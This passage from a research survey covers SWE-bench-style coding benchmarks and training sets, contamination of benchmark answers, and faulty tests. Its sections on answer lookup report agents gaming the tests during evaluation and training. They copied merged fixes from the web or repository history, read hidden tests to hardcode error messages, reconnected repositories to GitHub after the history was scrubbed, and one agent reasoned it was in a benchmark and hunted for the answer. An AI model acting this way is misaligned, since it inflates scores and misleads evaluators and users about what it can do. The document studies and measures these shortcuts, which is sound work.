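Sun and colleagues also report 68.2% when the reward model chooses among eight attempts. They define that model's input as including the task's hidden tests and the human fix, so the figure is not comparable with results from SWE-Gym's verifiers, which received only the agent's attempts.

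### What the totals count

The table puts these collections together.

| Collection | Year | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | Python | 6 TB |
| SWE-bench Extra | 2024 | about 6,400 | | Python | |
| SWE-smith, first release | 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | Python | 295 GB |
| SWE-rebench | 2025 | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python | One image per task |
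| SWE-Mirror | 2025 | about 60,000 | 40 | | 100 GB |
| SWE-World | 2026 | 16,600 | 3,763 | | No images |
| SWE-Universe | 2026 | 807,693 | 52,960 | More than 8 | One image per task, with shared layers |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | 32,079 | over 3,600 | 20 | One image per task |
| OpenSWE | 2026 | 45,320 | about 12,800 | Python | One image per task |

In July 2026, Prime Intellect published a catalogue of about 365,000 tasks in 23 sets, all of which run through one interface. Only about 198,000 of the tasks, in 11 sets, are software engineering tasks. Most of the rest are questions that require web research, and about 28,600 are command-line tasks. Nearly all the software engineering tasks broadly follow the SWE-bench format, in which an agent changes an existing codebase and hidden tests decide the result. The exception is a set of 50 investigation and design tasks, some of which also use a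 language model as a judge. SWE-smith's tasks, most of which have artificial bugs, make up 42% of the software engineering total.

The catalogue also contains 1,531 evaluation tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. These use the same interface as the training sets, so testing a model and training it now require largely the same software.

Some published tasks no longer work. Prime Intellect checked several collections by applying each task's gold patch and confirming that the tests passed, with up to ten retries. It also ran the tests on the unchanged code and removed tasks that counted as solved.

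| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| SWE-Lego, real issues only | 4,432 | 4,323 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |

The losses for SWE-rebench V2 include every task in some languages, because the images for those languages were broken. Other tasks failed because their tests depended on the network or gave different results from one run to the next. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that about 2,500 of the 21,336 tasks in the first SWE-rebench did not work on their machines. The totals in the first table are therefore closer to upper limits than to counts of usable tasks.

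### Use by model developers

Companies that train large models have built their own collections. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-weight open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages. An automatic pipeline installs each project and finds the commands that run its tests. A language model then writes code to read the test output so the pipeline can identify the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. As in SWE-bench Pro, the task descriptions include any requirements a solver needs to know to pass those tests.

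The developers also trained GLM-5 on the text of about 10 million issues paired with pull requests, without environments. These pairs are the same kind of material as the 19,000 training examples released with SWE-bench in 2023, but there are about 500 times as many.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, starts from models that have already had extensive RL. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their pipeline runs automatic tests on each task and drops tasks that would teach the model little. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Cognition used three times as many environments for the successor and started from a newer model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

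| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | | |
| DeepSWE 1.1, by Datacurve | | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |

Both models improved on every benchmark where Cognition reports scores from before and after its own training. This is good evidence that the earlier RL had left room for improvement. It is weaker evidence about the value of more environments, because Cognition changed its training methods and infrastructure at the same time. SWE-1.7's largest gain was on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition designed around the same principles as its training.

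SWE-2 also used a different reward. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks, a habit that a reward for success alone does nothing to discourage. Cognition therefore subtracted a penalty for cost:

R = S − λC,

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. λ depends on how much effort the user has asked for. At the medium setting, SWE-2 made its first edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. In November 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported another model trained from Kimi K3 with RL alone. It scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, where SWE-2 scored 24.1%.

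Cursor, which trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, runs hundreds of thousands of coding environments on its platform. These are running copies, many of which may belong to the same task, so the figure can't be compared with the totals above.

Other developers have disclosed less. Chen and colleagues note that Xiaomi and DeepSeek had reported using tens of thousands of such tasks or more without giving technical details of how they built them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the number or sources of the software environments they use for training. OpenAI's February 2026 article on Verified examines GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs that they had seen the benchmark's answers during training, but it does not describe OpenAI's own training environments.

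## Benchmark answers in the training data

Every SWE-bench task and its solution come from public code. Companies train language models on large amounts of such code, so a model may have been trained on a task's solution before being tested on it. This exposure, called contamination, can raise a model's score without making it better at coding. Several groups have shown that contamination affects SWE-bench Verified, but nobody has measured precisely how many points it adds.

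### Three kinds of exposure

People use the word contamination for three different situations.

| What the model saw in training | Example for the Django username task | What it means for the score |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own solution, tests or issue | The corrected username patterns | A leak, because the model can recall the answer |
| Other code or tasks from the same repository | Other Django bugs | Real knowledge, but the score says less about unfamiliar projects |
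| Tasks in the same format from other repositories | A moto bug from SWE-Gym | Ordinary preparation, like practising on old exam papers |

A company could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on many of the answers, because once maintainers merge a fix, later copies of the project include it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including Verified. More than 85% of the projects behind them appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and more than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' later code.

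It is harder to decide whether an agent's knowledge of a repository should count as cheating. A developer who has worked on Django for years will fix Django bugs faster than a newcomer, and few people would call that cheating. But a company that wants an agent for its own private code needs to know how the agent performs on a project it has never seen.

Every training collection described so far provides practice in the same format as SWE-bench. That practice can teach useful habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, as well as habits that help only on this kind of test. In either case, the model doesn't learn the answers in advance.

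The task itself can also contain the solution. *SWE-bench+*, a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, found that the solution appeared in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). Such tasks are too easy even for a model that hasn't memorized the answer.

### A parameter that the issue never mentioned

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One task, django__django-14725, was to add a way for a group of web forms to edit existing database records without creating new ones. The hidden tests turn this feature on through a parameter called `edit_only`. The issue doesn't specify that name, so a solution that used any other name would fail.

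GPT-5.2 chose the right name for the new parameter, `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's release notes list the parameter as a change in version 4.1. A developer working on the issue at the time could not have read those notes, because they describe the finished feature.

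Public documentation of the fix was enough to supply the missing requirement, so the model may never have seen the gold patch for this task. Remembering the official name helped only because the test unfairly rejected other reasonable names. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. Once a model has solved most of the fair tasks, remembering such details is one of the few ways left to raise its score.

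### GPT-5 as an interrogator

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to look for the same kind of knowledge in other models. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2 (the chat version), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, issue, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its questions, the other model's general instructions or the opening words of the other model's answer.

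After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed about the task beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people at OpenAI then reviewed the examples the company published. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced parts of the gold patch or the task text.

Of the published examples, the one from Gemini 3 Flash is the most convincing. GPT-5 prompted it for the task text and the patch, giving only the ID of the username task, django__django-11099. Gemini's answer had the right file and line numbers and corrected both patterns to `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. This pattern starts with `^`, as in the merged fix, instead of the `\A` suggested in Grosse's report, so Gemini must have learned it from the fix or from later Django code.

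GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and part of its issue, which says that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right method and wrote the same two lines that the human fix, or "gold patch," adds to stop the login if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls its answer the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for a username stored in a different field. There, they would make some logins fail on sites that identify people by email address.

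Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, together with the programmer's comment above them. The fix for the benchmark task deletes those lines, so they come from the version before the fix. GPT-5's question had also described the purpose of the change. The answer is good evidence that Claude's training data included Astropy's code, but weak evidence that it included the solution.

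OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks on which each model showed strong contamination, and even that number would not show how much of a model's score came from memory. A model that reveals a fix when an interrogator who knows the answer asks it 15 leading questions may not recall that fix during the test. It may also remember a fix that it could easily have worked out, or benefit from knowledge that it can't recite. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of Verified, which gives a rough sense of scale, but OpenAI did not report how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

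### Naming the file without seeing the code

Other researchers have compared tasks that models probably saw in training with tasks they probably did not. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of issues from Verified and several other sets, along with the project's name but no code, and asked which file needed to change. The table shows the share of correct answers on the four sets that have SWE-bench's format and use Python. The averages are calculated from values in the paper's charts, and the last column leaves out issues that mention file paths or import statements.

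| Source of the issues | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models | Average without file hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same repositories | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues concluded that the models remembered both particular tasks and the SWE-bench repositories in general. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. If general knowledge of the repositories explained the high scores, the models should score clearly higher on newer issues from them than on issues from other popular projects, but the averages are nearly the same. However, the newer issues can involve files that didn't exist when the models were trained, which may have made them harder.

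Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the code just before a passage that the gold patch changes and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks in Verified, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess, and they did not run this test on newer tasks for comparison.

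These experiments show what the models know, but none had a model work as an agent and submit a fix, so they don't measure how much that knowledge raises a model's resolve rate.

### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

Wu and colleagues estimated that effect by recalculating published scores without the tasks that a model had probably seen. They used two checks to identify those tasks.

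1. They gave the model the beginning of a code fragment from a project and checked whether it could supply a rare name that the context didn't reveal. Enough correct answers indicate that the model trained on that project.
2. They checked whether the fix for each task was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the text had changed too much to compare, they ran the task's tests on the later code.

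Every closed model examined passed the first check for all the repositories in Verified. After the second check, 174 of the 500 tasks remained for most of the top ten systems on the leaderboard, and 149 for the two that used GPT-5. On the remaining tasks, the ten systems' resolve rates were about 4 to 8 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 5.2% to 11.8%.

Part of this drop occurred because the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that should take a developer more than an hour make up 9% of Verified but 15% of the 174. If each system had kept its original success rate at every level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered the top system's score by 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost, and the score of the system with the largest drop by 3.1 of 8.3 points. Memory and any other differences between the two groups of tasks would account for the rest, about 2 and 5 points respectively.

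The relative loss was much larger for older models, at 42.5% for the best system using GPT-4, from 2023, and 17.6% for Claude 3.5, compared with 8.7% for Claude 4. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that newer models depend less on memory, but harder tasks would also hurt weaker models more, which could also explain the trend. Liang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus could recite far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may remember more of the benchmark while depending less on that memory.

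### The same tasks in disguised repositories

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks in Verified but disguised the projects, to avoid comparing different tasks. They renamed each project's files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. They also rephrased the issue, reordered the functions in the relevant files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A program translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the same tests could check the result.

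| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The figures for Gemini cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may help explain why its drop was the largest. The other three models attempted all 500 tasks.

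Changing the names had the largest effect, lowering the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own, while rephrasing the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents also needed much more effort to navigate the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one to submit the same fix.

Unfamiliar names could make any project harder to understand, even one the model had never seen. To check for this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 17.3% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise alone did not make the tasks harder, but the sample was small. A proportional drop as large as the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the check could have missed a smaller effect.

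The drops of 6 to 14 points also combine the effects of two kinds of exposure, because the disguise both makes a remembered fix harder to apply and removes the advantage of knowing how Django is organised. Rephrasing the issue had little effect, which suggests that models relied more on familiar code than on the benchmark's wording.

The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar estimates, from a few percentage points to somewhat over ten. That is enough to reorder the leading models, whose scores often differ by less, but far too little to explain the rise from 2% on the original benchmark in 2023 to around 80% on Verified. DeepSeek-v4-Flash still resolved two-thirds of the tasks when the projects were disguised.

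### What the training collections leave out

The leaks described so far come mostly from the public code and documents used in models' early training. A collection of training tasks could add another leak if it included tasks from the benchmark. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues chose SWE-Gym's 11 repositories from outside SWE-bench, and Yang and colleagues removed all 12 benchmark repositories before they built SWE-smith. Excluding these repositories keeps the benchmark's fixes out of the collection and prevents the model from getting extra practice on the same projects.

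OpenSWE has a narrower safeguard: it filters out the tasks in Verified. Fu and colleagues' general filters for pull requests require a Python project with at least five stars, a linked issue and a change to code outside the tests. They do not exclude the 12 repositories, so other Django tasks can remain in the collection. A task based on a later version of Django also includes the developers' fixes for earlier bugs. An agent that opens the validators file during such a task will see the corrected username patterns, even though the username task is not in the collection.

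Excluding whole repositories keeps benchmark answers out of the new training data, but it can't undo what the starting model learned earlier. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both trained Qwen-2.5-Coder, which had already learned from a large amount of public code. The best leaderboard system using that model resolved 32.8% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but 25.0% of those that Wu and colleagues judged the model unlikely to have seen.

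Training collections that exclude SWE-bench's repositories still share its format. SWE-smith also takes style samples from Verified and compares methods by their scores on Verified. These practices can fit a collection to the benchmark a little too closely, even though they don't reveal any answers.

### Training on one repository

Yang and colleagues also tested how much a model improves from training on a repository that appears in the benchmark. They used SymPy, a mathematics library and one of the 12 repositories excluded from SWE-smith. They took a version of its code from just before January 2022, made 1,276 tasks by editing syntax trees, and collected 700 successful trajectories. They then tested the model on the 22 SymPy tasks in Verified that were created after that date, so the training environment could not contain their fixes.

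A model with 7 billion weights resolved 21.2% of these tasks after training on the SymPy trajectories, compared with 13.6% after training instead on 700 trajectories from 100 repositories. The larger SWE-agent-LM-32B, which had already finished its general training, improved from 33.3% to 42.4% after further training on SymPy. Both models became slightly worse at tasks from other projects.

The extra training involved only artificial bugs in old code, so the gain can't come from new exposure to the answers. The models must have learned something about SymPy itself, or about working in it. A company that wants an agent for its own software might welcome this specialization, but on a benchmark with only 12 repositories, it could raise the score by about as much as the estimated effect of memory. However, the test had only 22 tasks, and each gain amounts to about two of them, which is too few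 to predict the effect across all 12 projects.

### The withdrawal from Verified and the replies

On 23 February 2026, 18 months after releasing Verified, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI argued that these gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. The company gave no measurement of that share. Its argument is strongest for the last few points, where faulty tests make remembered details most useful, and much weaker for the earlier gains.

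OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. With the same questioning method, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI also advised benchmark publishers to password-protect their files and include canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers find the files and remove them from training data. These measures apply only to the benchmark's files, so a model could still learn a fix from Django's own code.

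OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in Pro were broken. By then, developers had also begun to warn of leaks in Pro. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it marked the model's Pro score with an asterisk and a warning about memorization.

Anthropic continued to report the scores and added a check. For Claude Opus 4.7, it screened Verified, Pro and Multilingual for tasks that the model might have memorized. It said the model still led Opus 4.6 when those tasks were excluded. But its headline score of 64.3% on Pro included them, and the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic didn't identify the flagged tasks. Without that information, nobody outside the company can calculate a comparable score for another model. Ganhotra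 proposes that developers publish a second score for the cleaner part of a benchmark, along with the results of any audit.

Verified also remains in use elsewhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results for 484 of its tasks.

In a June post, Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejected the argument about contamination. Press pointed out that scores on SWE-bench and ProgramBench were close to zero at first, although the material was public, and concluded that models don't memorize the answers. The early results show that exposure alone isn't enough for a high score, but they don't rule out that later models, which can recall more, benefit from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced the Django username fix from the task's ID alone.

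## Looking up the published fix during the test

Even an agent with no memory of a benchmark task may find the answer while working on it. SWE-bench and most of its successors use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fix is on the web and sometimes in the files supplied with the task. Answer lookup means finding that fix during the test and using it. The harness grades only the finished change, so a copied fix scores 1, the same as one the agent worked out.

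CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data. Looking up the fix can raise a score even when the task is newer than everything in the model's training data.

### Where an agent can find the answer

Agents often have internet access because they need it to install a project's dependencies. They can use the same connection to find the merged pull request, the project's current code or a copy of the benchmark. In the Django username task, for example, an agent could download a later release of Django and read the corrected patterns.

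The fix can also be in the repository's history. People who build tasks usually copy the whole repository and then reset it to the version before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that resetting changes only which version counts as current. The later versions stay in storage until someone deletes them, and an agent that knows how the storage works can recover them.

### The repository-history flaw of 2025

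In 2025, Jacob Kahn of Meta told the SWE-bench team that agents could read later changes in the benchmark's environments, including the fix itself. The team replied that the code it had written to hide this history had turned out to be insufficient. It released new environment images without the later changes and did more cleaning in early 2026.

One member of the team said, based on a quick, preliminary search, that the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs. CAISI's logs from the time support that estimate. Of five models, only OpenAI's o3 solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading newer code, and it did so in 2 of 498 tasks. Claude Opus 4 came across later changes in the history, but never the fix it needed. CAISI estimated that models solved the task by looking up the fix in at least 0.1% of its logs for Verified.

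Another team member noted that only recent models seemed to exploit the flaw and suggested that they might have learned to do this in post-training, the stage after general pretraining that includes RL.

### Cursor's audit

By mid-2026, lookup was no longer rare. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which Cursor published in June 2026, describes an audit of 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Another model, given each issue and trajectory but not the test result, classified whether the agent had retrieved a known fix. It flagged 63% of the successful attempts as having done so.

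In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with the auditing model.

Agents could sometimes tell from the environment that a fix existed. In a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, but the bug didn't appear because the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. Another agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the error message they required directly into its code.

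Cursor then reran the models in a stricter harness, which replaced each repository's history with a single snapshot and blocked the internet except for the services agents use to install dependencies. On Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on lookup. Tasks it solved with a retrieved fix account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score dropped by only 14.1 points. The model could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix.

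The table gives some of Jain's results on Multilingual.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
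| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard harness but by 6 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 scores slightly higher than both GPT models in the standard harness and clearly lower in the strict one. The GPT models generally had smaller gaps between the two harnesses than the newest Claude model, and Jain did not see the same increase in the gap from one GPT version to the next.

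Cursor sells its own coding model and promotes a benchmark of private code, so it has an interest in showing that public scores are unreliable. But it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on Pro. Cursor's copies of the environments predated the SWE-bench team's repair, so the history was probably easier to exploit than it is in current images. That repair doesn't affect web lookup, which was far more common in the audit. Agents also tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

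The strict harness may still have allowed some lookups. The services that supply dependencies also offer newer versions of many projects, and CAISI had found o3 installing a newer version to read its code. But blocking the web and the history can remove information that an agent would use legitimately, which would make the gap too large.

### Other measurements

When the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, began running SWE-Bench Pro, it found agents retrieving fixes from the web and the repository history. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses. Opus 4.6 then scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The agent software may have differed, but the result fits Cursor's finding that this model gained almost nothing from looking up fixes.

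*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench Pro's public images could contain later repository history, which agents could read even with internet access disabled. All four Qwen models tested scored higher when given explicit instructions about using that history. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired version of the benchmark. Gui says this version removes leftover history, hidden tests and other leaks.

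In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark in its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent then rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. DeepSWE differs from Pro in other ways besides its resistance to lookup, so the change in ranking doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

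Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA ran a more controlled comparison in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They tested three open models on Multilingual, with three attempts per task. They removed later history from the environments and ran the tests with and without internet access. In some runs, they also told the agent to build its own solution without consulting published fixes, later history or remembered code.

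| Model | Internet on | Internet off | Internet on, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Turning off the internet lowered the scores by 9 to 13 points. The instruction alone lowered them by almost as much with the internet still available, so broken downloads or missing documentation are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop without internet.

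The same three models also judged, by majority vote, whether each agent had tried a shortcut, including writing code from memory. They flagged 61% to 90% of attempts under the standard instructions with internet access, and about the same share without it. The instruction to work independently reduced the share to between 10% and 14%. In a check on one model's trajectories, people agreed with the judges about attempted shortcuts 87.8% of the time.

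On Datacurve's DeepSWE, the judges again flagged more than half of the attempts under the standard instructions, but at most 7.7% of all attempts both used a shortcut successfully and solved the task. Agents may therefore search out of habit even when there is little to find. The number of attempted lookups is a poor measure of how much a score is inflated.

### Whether training taught the habit

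The SWE-bench team member's suggestion is plausible because an agent that copies the published fix during RL earns the full reward. Training can then make every action it took more likely, including the search. Agents that try to solve hard tasks themselves often earn nothing, so looking up the fix has the greatest advantage on those tasks.

Developers have seen agents in their training environments look up the published fix. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the repository history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5% and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of cases. Some of the history reading may have been legitimate. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behaviour in training and evaluation, including an agent that took the fix for a Django task from the history.

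Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes copying published fixes as a recurring problem in training agents on repository repairs. In a task from pytest, a Python testing tool, the agent installed a newer version of pytest and inspected its code. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples meant to discourage copying. It also searched its environments for other shortcuts and found many it had not seen during training.

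A student model trained to imitate a teacher may copy the teacher's searches for the published fix. Fu and colleagues filtered OpenSWE's trajectories to avoid reward hacking, but they checked for only one command, so an agent that obtained the fix another way would have passed the filter.

These reports show that agents look up fixes during training, but not that training strengthens the behavior. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to showing that it does. The model's developers had already removed later changes from the repository's history, but in the later stages of RL, the agents found many new ways to get them. Some reconnected the local repository to GitHub, while others downloaded a fresh copy. The developers then blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network tool.

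The strongest evidence comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team compared RL with and without a monitor. The monitor searched each trajectory for signs of a shortcut, such as opening the original pull request, and reduced the reward when it found one. The team regularly reviewed new trajectories and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

Without the monitor, a growing share of successes came from shortcuts as training went on. The next table shows the final results, where the total score is the sum of flagged and unflagged successes.

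| Benchmark | Total score without monitor | Flagged successes without monitor | Total score with monitor | Flagged successes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 77.8% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 0.7% |
| Multilingual | 74.5% | 23.8% | 67.2% | 0.8% |
| Pro | 54.0% | 20.6% | 50.4% | 0.1% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the model trained without the monitor higher on all three benchmarks. If flagged successes count as failures, however, that model scores 36.5% on Verified, compared with 65.0% for the model trained with the monitor. The lower score may understate the first model's ability, because it might have solved many of the flagged tasks without looking anything up. The same monitor was also used for both training and scoring, so the model trained with it may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor didn't detect.

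The experiment is good evidence that RL can strengthen the habit when nothing penalizes it. It doesn't show where the habit began, or how Anthropic's or OpenAI's models acquired theirs. A more capable model might also search more effectively even if training never rewarded searching.

Gui argues for the training explanation based on tests of nine models on 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The agents had no internet access or later repository history, but nearly every model still searched for the answer. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that its copy of the repository might still contain the fix. It searched the history, the network and the rest of the file system before returning to the task. This fits a habit learned in environments that leaked answers, but Gui didn't train any models to test that explanation.

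Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost none of this behaviour. Its only flagged action was inspecting installed packages while repairing a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. In Cursor's audit, however, the same model had looked up most of its successful fixes. Gui used different tasks and a harness that let agents read files but not edit them, and either difference might explain the contrast. Gui didn't test any GPT models.

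### When lookup invalidates a score

Many developers object to calling it cheating when an agent looks up a published fix. Programmers search the web, read a project's history and check whether a newer version has already fixed a bug. An employer would usually prefer an agent that finds an existing fix to one that spends an hour writing its own. Standard benchmark instructions often don't forbid looking up fixes, and the models in NVIDIA's experiment mostly stopped when told to.

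But a useful behaviour can still make a score misleading. CAISI's criterion is whether the agent used information beyond what the test intended and what would be available in the situation the test imitates. SWE-bench imitates the situation before anyone has fixed the bug. The developer who took on Grosse's username report could read Django's earlier history, but there was no finished fix to read. A company with a new bug in its private code has no fix to look up either, so a score that includes copied fixes overstates how much help the company can expect from the agent.

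Looking up a published fix would be legitimate in a test of whether an agent can find one and adapt it to an older version of a program. Reading the program's history from before the bug report is legitimate even on SWE-bench. Gui allows it, as do Ludwig and colleagues.

Some evaluators go further and ban all such reading. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a policy that forbids web access and common ways of viewing the history. If the agent software can't block the history commands, the evaluators count any success that used one as a failure. They acknowledge that some issues link to pages or images that the agent then can't open. The policy can also penalize an agent for checking why an old line of code was written, so it may make honest agents look less capable than they are.

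## Faulty tests, as a measure and as a reward

An agent can receive the wrong score even if it neither remembers nor looks up the answer. Developers wrote most of the tests in SWE-bench and its successors to check their own fixes, but the harness uses those tests to grade whatever change an agent submits. If the tests pass a wrong change or fail a correct one, the benchmark reports a wrong result, and RL trains the model on a wrong reward.

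### Correct changes that fail and wrong changes that pass

Faulty tests can reject a correct change (a false negative) or accept a wrong or incomplete one (a false positive). False negatives lower a model's score and false positives raise it, so an average score can look reasonable even if many individual results are wrong.

The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 produces false negatives. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developer who solved it put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the tests import it. A solution without a function of that name scores 0, because the test file stops with an import error before any test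 runs. SWE-bench's original filter checked for missing names of this kind, but the task passed both the filter and the human screening for Verified.

The tests for a SWE-Bench Pro task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, produce false positives. The task is to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes.

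### The audit of Verified

When OpenAI withdrew from Verified in February 2026, it also published an audit of the tests. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- 49 tasks have tests that insist on details of the implementation, as in the Pylint case.
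- 26 have tests for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One pull request for SymPy fixed three bugs in the same function, for example. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
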